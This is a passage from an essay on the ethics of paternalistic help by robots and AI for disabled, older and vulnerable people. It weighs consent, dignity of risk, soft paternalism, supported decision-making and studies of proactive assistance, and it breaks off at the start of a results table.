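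Critics also often object to stair-climbing wheelchairs. The Daily Beast's *The Tech Industry's Sudden Interest in Disabled People Is Hollow Inspiration Porn* describes one that costs $40,536, and the writer wonders whether it would fit in a Nissan Versa. Ghosh and colleagues object that such chairs do nothing about inaccessible buildings. When a video of one circulated online, a critic pointed out that there was a ramp next to the stairs. But many stairs don't have a ramp, and someone who wants to visit a friend on the second floor this weekend can't wait for the building to change. Some people might therefore want the chair, even though it is a bad substitute for ramps.

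Shew and Jackson both criticize decisions that designers make before anyone uses the product. Their critiques apply to the station robot even if it asks politely before offering its arm. Its designers assumed that blind travellers lack a guide, when a traveller might have told them that the station lacks audible announcements. A useless shoe for blind people wastes money and may spread a false idea of what they need, but it isn't imposed on anyone while it stays in the shop. It becomes imposed help when an institution adopts it for people who can't easily refuse, as when a school requires a blind pupil to wear the shoes and leave her cane at home.

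Designers who responded to these criticisms by avoiding disability altogether would cause a different problem. Jackson and her co-authors mention a school competition to help an imaginary blind student navigate a classroom. The organisers announced the winners on Twitter with a picture that had no text description. They had treated disability as a design challenge but neglected the blind people who might want to read about the competition.

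Disabled people can also lose out because others don't recognise their disabilities. *Living Disability Theory* (Hofmann, Mankoff and Bennett, 2020) starts from occasions when people misunderstood the researchers' own disabilities, partly because they expected clearly defined impairments. Designing a robot to offer help only when it detects a cane or a wheelchair would build in the same expectation.

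### Needing help and running one's own life

Supporters of relational autonomy think a person's ability to run her own life comes in degrees and depends partly on the people and institutions around her. They reject the common view that needing help is a sign of lacking autonomy. María, for example, might have more control over her life with a neighbour who comes when she calls than with nobody to call.

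Researchers who study assistive technology often confuse autonomy with independence. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, analysed 90 papers from 2011 to 2025 on the social side of this technology and found that they often used "autonomy" to mean doing things without other people. They reserve the word for acting according to one's own values, which includes choosing whether to do something alone. By this definition, a woman who tells her assistant exactly how she wants her hair done is autonomous, even though she depends on someone else to do it. A man who has to cook for himself because nobody will help him is independent but has little autonomy.

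Independence may also be less common than it looks. A power wheelchair user who travels alone still relies on paved roads, electricity and someone to repair the chair. Other commuters rely on roads, electricity and train drivers, but people don't consider them incapable for it.

Interdependence, the idea that people rely on one another, became influential in this field through a 2018 paper by Cynthia Bennett and colleagues. According to Jang and colleagues' summary, Bennett's team asks researchers to look at the relations between people, technologies and their surroundings, and to notice that help goes in both directions. The team also asks researchers to recognise disabled people's contributions and to question hierarchies based on ability. Ghosh and colleagues draw on a similar idea of community care, in which disabled people support each other and nobody is only a patient.

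Disability-ethics critiques challenge the assumption behind much imposed help that a person either copes alone or needs someone to take over. If a station closed its usual entrance, a blind traveller might want a passer-by to describe the new layout and then leave her to find her own way. The next day she might explain the layout to a lost tourist.

### Independence or interdependence

Disability scholars disagree about how much of the old ideal of independence to keep. The independent living movement, as Shew describes it in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, demanded that disabled people have the same autonomy, rights and freedoms as everyone else. It campaigned for technology that would help people stay out of segregated institutions. To someone who has escaped an institution, praise for relying on others could sound like an argument for going back.

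Critics of the ideal reply that it leaves out people with high support needs. Researchers have traditionally judged assistive technology by how many tasks users complete and how quickly they can manage without help. Someone who will always need another person to feed her fails by that standard, however much say she has over her meals. Even people who could do a task alone may not want to. In one study that Jang and colleagues cite, wheelchair users sometimes preferred to have a carer do something because using the technology wasn't worth the effort.

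Interdependence has risks too. Jang and colleagues also describe research on people with intellectual disabilities, whose relationships with personal assistants could give them a sense of belonging but left them vulnerable to the assistants' schedules and attitudes, and to assistants leaving. In a study of blind and sighted people who lived or worked closely together, preparing things jointly helped the blind partner act alone later, but support the blind partner needed could still be frustrating.

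Bennett and colleagues offered interdependence as a complement to independence, without saying how to choose between them. Jang and colleagues answer that the disabled person should choose and also set the terms. They call this power "relational sovereignty" and treat it as separate from whether anyone else is involved.

| | Alone | With others |
|---|---|---|
| **She sets the terms** | She takes half an hour to dress because she enjoys doing it herself | She tells an assistant what to lay out and when to come |
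| **Others set the terms** | She dresses herself because nobody will pay for an assistant | Staff dress her at six because their shift ends at seven |

*Invented examples of getting dressed, using the two distinctions made by Jang and colleagues.*

For Jang and colleagues, dependence means that other people set the terms, so it can occur in either column. This resolves much of the disagreement between defenders of independence and defenders of interdependence, because both can object to the bottom row. But the woman can choose between the two cells in the top row only if somebody funds the assistant. If her sister is the only available helper, the sister also has a say. Setting the terms also requires a way to express them, and some people can't ask for what they want in words.

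One response is to let a robot take its cues from more than one person. In *Relational autonomy with robots*, Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) study robots that help people eat, and argue that robots able to adapt to several people and situations can support a patient's autonomy. For example, a patient who can't speak might turn his head when he has had enough. A nurse who knows this could tell the robot to stop, but a robot that took instructions only from the patient would miss this. However, a robot that takes instructions from nurses could also obey one who is in a hurry and wants him to finish his lunch.

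### The dignity of risk

Care that keeps someone safe may still treat them badly. Robert Perske, who ran an association for children with intellectual disabilities in Omaha, wrote about this in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses a term that people now avoid. He reported that staff at programmes he had visited in Denmark and Sweden were increasingly willing to let people with intellectual disabilities take ordinary risks.

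Perske gives three reasons to do the same in America. Denying people normal risks harms their sense of their own dignity, and Perske warned of a "dehumanising indignity in safety". It also holds back their development, since people learn to cross roads partly by crossing them. Finally, it lowers them in the eyes of others, who see that they aren't trusted. This last reason is especially relevant to a robot in a public place, because everyone on the concourse can see whom it escorts down the stairs.

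He recommended a "fair and prudent share" of risk, suited to what a person can do, rather than unlimited risk, which requires a difficult judgement in each case. The blog post *dignity of risk* (2011) describes clinicians and families having to decide how much risk is acceptable for a frail older woman who may fall but loves her apartment, and for a young man with a developmental disability who may choke but takes great pleasure in his meals. The writer found suicidal patients a harder problem for the idea.

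In both of the easier examples, the risk comes with something the person values, which is a useful check on appeals to dignity of risk. A care home that cut its night staff and described the extra falls as dignity of risk would be neglecting its residents, because they gain nothing from the added risk. Similarly, the man who is losing his sight and walking towards an unfenced drop at the station isn't exercising his dignity if he doesn't know the drop is there. Telling him would leave him free to go where he likes.

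The principle doesn't clearly favour either side in María's case. A robot that reports every stumble might make her afraid to take risks. But if the realistic alternative is assisted living, a robot that calls for help after a serious fall might let her keep living alone with more risk than anyone would otherwise accept. That would be a good argument for Matthew to put to her, but he shouldn't treat it as permission to plug the robot in.

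### Whose decision it is

Some philosophers object to paternalism mainly because of what it expresses about the person. *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect* (Barclay, 2024) sets out this view, then turns part of it against its usual supporters. On this view, paternalists distrust another person's judgement about her own good and think their own is better. Paternalism can therefore occur without interference. In an example from Seana Shiffrin, someone refuses to help a friend build a bookcase because the friend asks for help too often and ought to learn carpentry.

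A robot can be paternalistic by withholding help. An experiment with puzzles in nursing homes suggested that encouraging people preserves their skills better than doing the task for them. But if a resident asks a care robot to do up her buttons, and its designers have programmed it to refuse so that she keeps in practice, they have put their judgement in place of hers, when she may prefer to save her energy for the garden.

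Even doing exactly what a person wants can be paternalistic. Barclay uses the philosopher Daniel Groll's example of Bob, a patient who is competent to decide and refuses a feeding tube. His surgeon weighs the medical risk against the distress of forcing it on him, and tells him, "I have decided you won't have" one. Bob gets his way, but he can reasonably reply that it wasn't her decision. His refusal should have settled the matter like an order, excluding her calculations about his welfare. Groll calls a will with this authority "structurally decisive". The surgeon treated Bob's will as only "substantively decisive", meaning it happened to outweigh everything else.

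Software can act differently depending on whether it treats a refusal of help as an order or as evidence about the person's welfare. Suppose a station robot's program gives every refusal a large negative weight and adds it to the expected benefit of guiding someone. A blind traveller says no, the total falls below zero, and the robot leaves her alone. The next morning the platforms are icy, so the expected benefit is higher, and the robot takes her arm although she has refused again. On both days the program treated her refusal as evidence. If it had treated her refusal as an order, the robot could have warned her about the ice but would not have taken her arm.

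Matthew could make the surgeon's mistake too. If he says, "All right, Mum, I've decided not to send the robot, because it would upset you", María may be relieved and still feel that he has missed the point.

Groll contrasts Bob with Carl, who also refuses the tube but lacks the capacity to make medical decisions. Carl's surgeon gives his wishes great weight and again decides against the tube, and Groll sees nothing odd in her saying that she decided. This is surrogate decision-making, in which somebody else decides for a person, even if they do what the person wants. Many disability advocates want to replace it with supported decision-making, in which others explain the options or help the person communicate, but the person's decision is final. They argue that much of what people call incapacity comes from a lack of support, and that nearly everyone could make their own decisions with enough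 of it. History also supports their case, since guardians used to ignore people's wishes almost routinely.

Barclay agrees that surrogate decisions have done great harm, but argues that they often express more respect for people with severe or profound lifelong cognitive disabilities than supported decisions do. She thinks supported decision-making can suggest that people with cognitive disabilities have less moral worth than others. For example, a man with a severe cognitive disability might refuse treatment for an infected tooth because the dentist's chair frightens him, and nobody can get him to understand that the treatment would stop the pain. If his family would never let another relative suffer for that reason, treating his refusal as final could suggest that his pain matters less than theirs.

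She also argues that supported decision-making can suggest that people with profound intellectual disabilities lack rich inner lives. Supporters might see a woman smile when her brother mentions the seaside and record that she has decided to move there. They mean to honour her wishes, but they have reduced whatever she was feeling to a decision about where to live.

These arguments count against the view that stepping back is always the respectful choice, but they don't settle which choice is respectful in a given case. One family may see leaving the tooth alone as respect, while another may see it as indifference. Some newer laws also narrow the practical gap between surrogate and supported decision-making. In Victoria, Australia, surrogates must give effect to a person's will and preferences as far as is practicable and appropriate, unless this would cause the person serious harm. A surrogate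 and a team of supporters might often do the same thing, though they would still disagree about whose decision it was.

Barclay's argument is also of little use for a machine that assesses people by appearance. It concerns people with severe, lifelong cognitive disabilities, which others come to understand by knowing the person well. A camera and microphone at a station might pick up a man's slurred speech and jerky movements, but he could be an accountant with cerebral palsy on his way to work.

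## When protecting someone without consent can be justified

Even critics of imposed help would probably want the station robot to act when the man who is losing his sight walks towards an unfenced drop. If he is three metres away and walks at an ordinary 1.4 metres a second, he will reach the edge in about two seconds. Asking "Excuse me, would you like any help?" takes about that long, and he would still have to hear the question and answer it, so waiting for his consent would amount to letting him fall.

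### The duty to protect

The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable*, argues that most of our duties arise because other people are vulnerable to what we choose to do, not because we made promises or contracts. A stranger who is the only person near a badly injured man has a duty to call an ambulance, although he never agreed to help. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, quote Goodin's remark that duties are mostly "things that just happen to you". On this view, people are always vulnerable to someone in particular, and the more our choices can affect someone's interests, the greater our responsibility to them.

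The argument applies directly to the station. Once a company installs a robot that can detect a man near a drop and reach him in time, his safety depends partly on how the company programmed it. The company never promised to look after him, but Goodin wouldn't accept that as an excuse. Programming the robot to do nothing until someone consents is also a choice that affects him.

Some people can't consent at all, such as babies and people who are unconscious or delirious with fever. A rule that always required consent would protect them the least, even though they are the least able to protect themselves. This seems to me the best argument for the protective view, and any account of what is wrong with paternalism has to allow for it.

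Rogers and her co-authors sympathise with Goodin, but he thinks it makes no difference how someone became vulnerable, and they follow the philosopher Eva Kittay in thinking that it often does. If the company left the drop unfenced, for example, it owes its passengers a fence, and a robot that catches them is a poor substitute. They also object that Goodin aims to protect vulnerable people but says too little about supporting their ability to act for themselves, which could lead to unwarranted paternalism.

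Protection can also harm the people it is meant for. Research ethics committees have kept pregnant women, children and older people out of medical trials, so doctors know less about which treatments work for them. Rogers and colleagues also criticise the Australian government's 2007 emergency intervention in the Northern Territory, which followed an inquiry into child sexual abuse in remote Aboriginal communities. The inquiry had traced the abuse partly to dispossession and a lack of services. Rogers and colleagues argue that the government treated vulnerability as a lack of competence and created new vulnerabilities.

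Goodin's argument therefore shows that someone has to respond to the man at the drop, but not how. If there is time to shout "Stop, there's a drop ahead", that may be all the company owes him.

### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's test

John Stuart Mill's liberty principle allows people to interfere with an adult only to prevent harm to others, not merely for the adult's own good. But Mill thought that if someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back. Mill reasoned that liberty consists in doing what one wants, and the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

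Mill kept this permission narrow. When harm is possible but not certain, he thought only the person at risk can judge whether the risk is worth taking. In his view, others should warn him and then leave him alone, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. The station robot could therefore catch the man at the drop, but it couldn't steer the blind traveller away from the stairs just because she might trip. Her white cane is no evidence that she has overlooked the stairs, since she uses it to find them.

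The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this reasoning into soft paternalism, which permits intervention when a person's choice isn't informed, voluntary or competent, and also permits a delay long enough to find out whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts Mill's example by supposing that the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back until someone found out whether he knew the bridge was unsafe, then let him cross if he did. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes permissible to stop him even if he knew.

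Soft paternalism lets a robot act first and ask afterwards, but only if it has some reason to doubt this particular person's choice. Looking old or using a wheelchair isn't such a reason. The robot must also be able to find out what the person knows and then let go. A robot that can grip someone but can't understand "I know, leave me alone" would turn a brief check into hard paternalism, because nothing the person said could end it.

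### Substituting and distrusting another person's judgement

Mill ruled out compelling people for their own good but accepted reasoning and pleading with them. Cholbi (2016) notes in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* that this suggests a different account of why paternalism is wrong, in which paternalists bypass a person's reason as well as restrict what the person can do.

*Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018) describes Seana Shiffrin's account, in which a paternalist puts her own judgement or action in place of another person's, on a matter properly under that person's control, because she thinks hers is better in some respect. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong thinks that paternalists act on a negative judgement of someone's ability to advance their own interests, and so fail to treat them as a free and equal citizen.

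Groll tests the connection with rights using an example in which Fatima wants to go to a loud concert that may damage her hearing. Her friend Rob hides his own car keys, knowing that she would otherwise take the car. She has no right to his car, but Groll still thinks Rob wrongs her, because competent adults have a right that no one else act solely for their good without some kind of permission. Gifts and charity usually meet this condition because the giver assumes that the recipient wants them and would stop if the recipient didn't.

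This is useful against a defence that companies might make. Suppose a driverless taxi refuses to take an old man to the same concert, to protect his hearing. The company could say that it owns the car and doesn't have to carry anyone. That would be a fair answer if the battery were flat, but it doesn't justify refusing him because it thinks he has chosen badly.

Quong's argument is more open to doubt. In *Paternalism at a Distance*, Turner (2024) replies that people can have equal moral status without having equally good judgement. Everyone makes mistakes, and noticing that a man has misread the departure board doesn't mean regarding him as a lesser person. Turner is more worried about social status, because onlookers who see someone treated as incompetent may start to think less of him.

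Quong and Turner also disagree about general rules. Quong finds them disrespectful because they ignore differences between individuals, whereas Turner thinks a law for everyone is often more respectful because it stigmatises nobody. If Turner is right, glass doors along the platform edge are better than a robot that follows people who look frail. Like a busybody, the robot singles people out, and it lacks the personal knowledge that might excuse a friend for doing so. The robot is a poor solution on Quong's view too, since looking frail reveals very little about a person.

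Cholbi thinks paternalism is always a serious objection to an act but not always a decisive one. One has to weigh how much the person gains against how far the act intrudes on their reasoning. Shouting to save someone's life, for example, benefits them greatly and intrudes very little.

### Whether a machine can disrespect anyone

Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is, because of what it expresses, whatever the intention behind it. This account can apply to a robot that has no opinion of the people it helps, which might seem exempt if the wrong lay in what the paternalist thinks of the other person. A notice barring unaccompanied wheelchair users from a lift would insult them although the notice has no opinions, and a robot that takes hold of every cane user can be insulting in the same way.

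*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 248 publications and found concerns that toy-like or childlike robots could infantilise their users.

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, deny that present AI systems can literally respect or disrespect anyone. They compare these systems to clocks. A clock ought to show the right time, but the duty to ensure this belongs to people such as the clockmaker and the seller, not to the clock. Similarly, an AI system ought to be built so that it doesn't convey that someone is incapable of running their own life, and its designers and users have the duty to ensure this.

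Kühler disagrees, arguing that the paternalist is the AI system itself, because as AI health apps analyse data and tailor their advice with less human direction, nobody can trace the paternalism back to the engineers. But even if no engineer foresaw a particular piece of advice, someone decided what the app should aim for and whether it could act without asking, and those decisions are enough to hold people responsible.

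The team behind the grey-haired engineer's assistant may never have felt contempt for older people or thought that they can't follow equations. The Oxford Uehiro Centre describes age bias entering AI through the data as well as through designers' beliefs. Cholbi compares paternalism to cruelty, which people can commit by accident or through ignorance. If the team failed to check what the assistant leaves out for older callers, that would be careless, and such carelessness can itself be disrespectful.

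Ho, in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, argues that paternalism from a robot is harder to justify than the same act from a person, other things being equal. People have relationships in which they expect goodwill from one another, and Ho thinks this gives them a reason to step in that robots lack. These relationships also matter afterwards, because someone who resents a human rescuer can tell her so, and she can apologise. Resenting a robot is pointless, since the resentment belongs with whoever designed or deployed it.

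Ho is probably right about the resentment, but the extra reason to step in is less convincing. In one of Ho's examples, Jane falls on some stairs, waves a stranger away and says she can get up by herself. Ho thinks the stranger might still be justified in helping her up, but many disabled people are tired of that sort of well-meant help. Fox (2019) makes the more modest claim that real concern makes a paternalist less blameworthy for a wrongful act. If Matthew installed the robot in María's home against her wishes, such concern would reduce his blame but wouldn't make the act permissible.

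### A person about to fall onto a track

All these accounts allow someone to stop a person who is about to step off a platform by mistake. He doesn't want to fall, so stopping him carries out his wishes. Stopping him implies only that he hasn't seen the edge, which could happen to anyone.

He may know about the edge and intend to die. A soft paternalist could still hold him back long enough to find out whether he is fit to make that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who know they could become depressed might all agree in advance to such short interventions. The liberty principle also permits stopping him, because it protects the train driver and the passengers.

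A robot can judge whether a man near a platform edge is in danger from his distance to the edge, his direction and his speed, which are better evidence than his age or his cane. A blind woman standing half a metre from the edge may know exactly where it is, and a robot that seized her could make her fall. Designers should therefore start with a loud warning and a signal to the train, and make touching someone the last resort.

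### An older adult on a chair

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who write about the ethics of robots, imagined a care robot that detects an older person climbing on a chair to reach something. It could restrain the person to prevent a fall, but the Sharkeys worried that this would be a step towards authoritarian robotics.

The case of a ninety-year-old woman standing on a chair differs from Mill's example of the unsafe bridge because she will probably get down safely, and she presumably knows that chairs can tip. Mill would only warn her. Feinberg would have no reason to doubt that her choice was voluntary unless she showed signs of confusion. Someone who favors protecting her can reply that a broken hip at her age may end her ability to live independently, so even a small chance of a fall matters a great deal.

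Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, accept that a fall that is minor at 45 can be major at 90, but they argue that the threshold for interference has to be quite high, or concern for safety would leave older people very little autonomy. Someone who would rather have a week of bruises than stay in her seat should be free to get up, and to switch off the robot's reminders about her walking frame. Their framework is for older people who have the capacity to make their own decisions, and it normally gives autonomy priority over values that conflict with it.

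Sorell and Draper make exceptions when life is at stake. In another of the Sharkeys' cases, a user tells a lifting robot to drop them over a high balcony. Sorell and Draper think the robot should refuse, because it normally couldn't tell whether the request was competent. Refusing leaves the user as free as they were before. Restraining the woman on the chair would reduce her freedom, so uncertainty about her competence doesn't justify it in the same way.

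Sorell and Draper also describe a flood sensor that turns off the water and then asks the user what to do next. This is a good example of soft paternalism because the delay does no harm and the user still decides. The equivalent for the chair might be to move close enough to steady it and ask what she is trying to reach. Grabbing her would be worse in every way, including for her safety.

### A person with dementia

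At two on a January morning, Ruth, who has dementia, walks to the front door of her care home in a nightdress. She says she is going to work, although she retired thirty years ago. Her dementia alone doesn't show that she can't make decisions. In England and Wales, for example, the legal test is whether a person can make a particular decision at the time it arises, and Ruth may be able to decide at lunch to sit in the garden.

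International law goes further in Article 12 of the UN disability convention, which says that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. This means the law must recognise them as people who hold rights and make decisions. Governments must also give them access to the support they need to exercise that capacity. This duty is the legal basis for the supported decision-making described earlier. Ruth's supporters might bring in a friend who understands her, or record her wishes while she can still express them clearly.

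Lawyers disagree about whether Article 12 of the UN disability convention ever lets one person decide for another. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities argued in 2014 that it does not, even in a crisis, and wants countries to abolish substituted decision-making. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the Committee says others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than their own view of the person's best interests.

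When Australia ratified the convention, it declared that the convention allows substituted decisions as a last resort. Canada reserved the right to keep using them in appropriate circumstances. Supporters of this reading can point out that Article 12 requires safeguards, including that measures be proportionate, as short as possible and subject to regular independent review. These safeguards would make most sense if some measures overrode people's wishes. The Committee's supporters can answer that support needs safeguards too, because helpers may manipulate the people they support.

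Both sides might do the same thing that night. Ruth wants to get to work and doesn't want to freeze, so keeping her indoors while someone talks to her is a fair interpretation of her will, much as turning the man back from the bridge was. They would disagree if Ruth calmly tried to leave every afternoon because she hated the home. The Committee would want her supporters to help her find somewhere else to live, while under the Australian reading someone might eventually decide that she had to stay.

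Neither reading justifies a door that locks whenever a camera classifies somebody as confused. The camera can't detect dementia, and nobody has tried to support the person or arranged a review. An alarm that brings staff to the door would be much easier to defend, especially if Ruth had agreed to it earlier.

### A child

Shiffrin doesn't consider it paternalism to treat children as children. In another of Groll's examples, Fatima's father won't let her go to the concert because she is ten, and this doesn't seem wrong. But Groll assumes that the father is entitled to decide, and a station company doesn't gain a parent's authority by detecting a child on camera.

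Under Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which covers people under 18, parents should guide children in a way that fits their evolving capacities, so the guidance should decrease as children become more able to exercise their rights themselves. Article 12 gives any child who can form views the right to express them in all matters affecting the child. Adults must hear those views before deciding and give them due weight according to the child's age and maturity, though the child doesn't always get the final say.

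A robot that finds a four-year-old alone on a station platform should keep her from the edge and fetch someone. An eleven-year-old with a ticket may be on her usual Friday trip to her grandmother's, and asking her could settle the matter. A sixteen-year-old on the way to college needs no attention. Software that puts all under-18s in one category can't make these distinctions. ChatGPT's teen mode seems to have the same weakness, since testers found that it answered 13- and 17-year-olds alike.

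The exemption for children also does not cover the 1.30-metre passenger in the driverless taxi, because she is thirty-four. The refusal is hard paternalism even if the company sincerely thinks she is a child. That mistake might reduce the company's blame without making the refusal acceptable.

### Choosing between a false alarm and a miss

The rule given earlier for cars also works here. Acting is justified when the probability that someone needs protection is above *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm of a false alarm and *M* is the harm of a miss. Each harm depends on how severe the error is, whether anyone can reverse it, and who has to correct it.

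| Error | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Who has to correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter treats an adult as a child | Adult loses access to some material | Usually, if the adult has identity documents | The adult |
| Content filter treats a child as an adult | Child may see harmful material | The setting, but not what the child has seen | A parent, if one notices |
| Officials treat an adult asylum seeker as a child | Possible danger to children housed with the adult | The placement, but not any harm to a child | Officials, at a later assessment |
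| Officials treat a child asylum seeker as an adult | Child may share a room with adults, or face detention or removal | Sometimes, but not the time in detention | The child, often without a lawyer |

A filter can reasonably use different thresholds for different material. Suppose that for ordinary material, such as a violent film scene, failing to restrict a child is four times as bad as restricting an adult. The filter should then restrict anyone with more than a 20% chance of being a child. For sexual role play, failing to restrict a child might be nineteen times as bad, and the threshold would fall to 5%.

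Suppose an adult has no passport and can't get the restriction lifted for months. If that makes the false alarm six times as harmful, the threshold for the film scene rises from 20% to 60%. Making mistakes easy to correct therefore benefits children too, because the company can then restrict users whose age is uncertain without doing much harm to the adults among them.

For the asylum decision, suppose that treating a child as an adult is nineteen times as bad as treating an adult as a child. Officials should then treat anyone as a child if the chance that they are one is above 5%. If officials housed people of uncertain age in supervised single rooms, an adult among them would pose less danger to children, and the threshold could fall further. All these figures are invented, but they illustrate how a 10% chance of being under 18 could be too low to justify hiding a film scene and still high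 enough to justify treating someone as a child in the asylum system. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child similarly asks officials to give the benefit of the doubt to anyone who may be a child.

The asylum software described earlier tends to overestimate teenagers' ages in border pictures. If it estimates that someone is 19, there is still a good chance the person is a child, so officials shouldn't treat them as an adult because of that estimate.

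A competent adult's refusal to be touched should settle the matter regardless of the calculation, just as Bob's refusal of the feeding tube should have. The rule is better suited to deciding what to do before the person has had a chance to answer.

Someone also has to choose the values of *F* and *M*. Thoma (2022) calls a related difficulty the moral proxy problem, which arises when it is unclear whether a machine is deciding on behalf of its user or of its designers and regulators. The woman on the chair could choose how cautious her robot should be and accept the risk of a fall, but a filter's users and a young asylum seeker must accept a threshold that someone else chose. The people who choose it seldom have to find the passport or the lawyer, so they are likely to underestimate the harm a mistake does. Making the company or the Home Office pay for a prompt second check would give them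 a reason to take that harm into account.

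## Asking first, and letting people state their own needs

A robot in a station can ask most people who might want help what they want, because they have minutes to answer. The man walking towards the unfenced drop had about two seconds left, which was too little time to ask him.

### An offer, step by step

Suppose the station has closed the stairs that the blind traveller takes every weekday. She finds the barrier with her cane, turns away, comes back and stops.

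A well-designed robot would speak to her because she has walked up to closed stairs twice, not because she is blind. That would be a good reason to speak to a sighted commuter too. Her cane should affect only how the robot communicates, since pointing at a sign would not help her.

The robot stops a couple of metres away and says, "I'm a station robot. These stairs are closed. Would you like directions to another way up?" It identifies itself because she can't see who is talking. It tells her the stairs are closed before she accepts any help because she can use that information even if she declines directions. It doesn't touch her. An article in The Conversation about the Dignity Project, a research and advocacy programme at Griffith University in Australia, advises people never to touch a disabled person, their aid or their support animal without asking.

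Then the robot waits for an answer. She may be listening to an announcement, so her silence doesn't mean yes. If a passenger might be deaf, the robot could also show the question on a screen before giving up.

If she says no, it moves away and doesn't repeat the offer unless something changes, such as the other staircase closing too. The article in The Conversation recommends accepting even a short or angry refusal, which may come from a history of discrimination.

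If she says yes, the robot still has to ask how to help. She might want a description of the route, or a handle that she can let go of. One participant in the Dignity Project wanted people to "provide the help I ask for, rather than doing what [you think] I needed". In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), people who discussed robotic furniture for older adults' homes often wanted it to ask before it closed a drawer or moved, and to tell them where it was going and why.

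The traveller must also be able to stop the robot at any point. In *The Design of On-Body Robots for Older Adults* (2025), Norman, a 69-year-old man, said that a robot should stop immediately when told to, then ask whether to do something different or give up. But if the traveller stops the robot halfway across the concourse, it should tell her where she is, and a robot lifting someone out of bed has to put them down safely before it lets go.

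Finally, the robot may ask whether to remember that she likes spoken directions, and it should store nothing if she says no. The timing of these questions matters. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) surveyed 200 people about when a coaching robot should ask permission to share their information. Half wanted it to ask both beforehand and at the moment of sharing, and 99 wanted it to ask only beforehand, when they were alone with it. Only one person wanted it to ask just at the moment of sharing, perhaps because it is hard to say no in front of the people waiting to hear the information.

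The article in The Conversation points out that even a polite offer can be a mistake if it draws attention to someone in public. A robot that calls across the concourse to ask a man whether he needs the toilet would probably embarrass him, even though it asked before helping.

### Who should start

People are slow to ask for help, which is a drawback of designing robots that avoid unwelcome offers by never speaking first. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots*, San Martin, Hagenow and colleagues (2025) had 20 people build a 32-piece puzzle with a robot arm that fetched parts. They hid the twenty-third piece in a cardboard box so that everybody would get stuck. Participants could say "need help" at any time to reach a human assistant outside the room.

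On average, they took 2.1 minutes to ask after realising that they needed help. Four people took more than three minutes, and two never asked at all. Most showed clear signs of frustration while they were stuck, such as touching their faces or panting. In interviews afterwards, 11 were open to help from a robot but only six to help from a person, and some expected that they would ask a robot sooner. That fits the earlier suggestion that people may find it easier to refuse a robot. But only a person had helped them, so they were imagining what a robot helper would be like.

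Other experiments have compared robots that wait with robots that take the initiative. *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues, 2016) found that 18 people worked most smoothly with a robot that helped whenever it could. Yet they preferred choosing when the robot helped over having it step in only when they needed it. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), another 18 people built a coloured tower from memory. They worked alone, with a robot that helped on request, and with one that brought bricks and pointed out errors unasked. Twelve preferred the robot that acted unasked, although a robot's help made the task take longer.

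In *When May I Help You?* (2026), pairs of people tried to get out of an escape room with help from a humanoid robot. The success rate was somewhat higher, at about 93%, with the robot that spoke only when addressed. People who had used language models before also solved the early puzzles faster with that robot.

These studies suggest that many people like a robot that takes the initiative in a shared task. They are weak evidence about the station, because the participants had volunteered to work with a robot, and being passed a brick doesn't imply that you look incapable of picking it up. *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* found that participants welcomed unrequested help when their hands were full or for routines such as taking medication, but otherwise mostly preferred to ask. According to *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), earlier research found that people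 who use robots for eating or getting around want to stay in control at various points of the robot's movement.

A robot could also look for signs that someone is about to ask. Kato, Kanda and Ishiguro (2015), in *May I help you?*, modelled how shopping mall staff politely approach visitors, on the view that staff should neither talk to everyone in sight nor wait for visitors to speak. ATR's accompanying *Dataset* contains the walking paths of people who meant to ask a robot for help or talk to it, and of others who apparently didn't. Someone's path is better evidence than their body type because it shows what they are trying to do. But a blind visitor won't head for a robot she can't see, so software trained on sighted people's paths could easily overlook her.

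### Timing and wording

Some of the most detailed evidence on when to offer help comes from programmers. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) recorded 398 occasions when an AI assistant offered unrequested help. Programmers accepted the help in 53% of them and ignored or didn't notice it in 35%. The other 12% were disruptive. Offers worked best just after someone had changed several lines, written a comment or run the program. Idleness was a poor cue, since a programmer who has stopped typing may be thinking, and participants preferred to try for themselves before asking. A passenger staring at a departure board may also be thinking, and would probably prefer to try first too.

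Too many offers can put people off even when the help is good. In *Need Help?* (2024), participants tended to pass more tests with every version of a coding assistant that made unprompted suggestions than with an ordinary chat assistant. But they generally didn't prefer the version that made suggestions most often.

Wording matters too. The 20 people who tested *ProAgent* (2025), an assistant that uses sensors to follow what its user is doing, preferred concrete information, such as arrival times and price comparisons. They often found being asked generally whether they needed help an unnecessary interruption. For the station, this favours "The lift is out of order, and there's a ramp by platform 2" over "Do you need any help?" The first gives passengers useful information without implying anything about what they can do.

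*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports the most awkward result for anyone who recommends asking first. Working adults in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client and getting help with it. They then rated how much the helper threatened their sense of being good at their job, for example by making them question their competence. The first experiment had 761 participants and compared a colleague with ChatGPT. The second had 571 and used an invented assistant built into PowerPoint, which either offered to help or drafted the slides without asking first.

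| How the help began | Colleague | ChatGPT | PowerPoint assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
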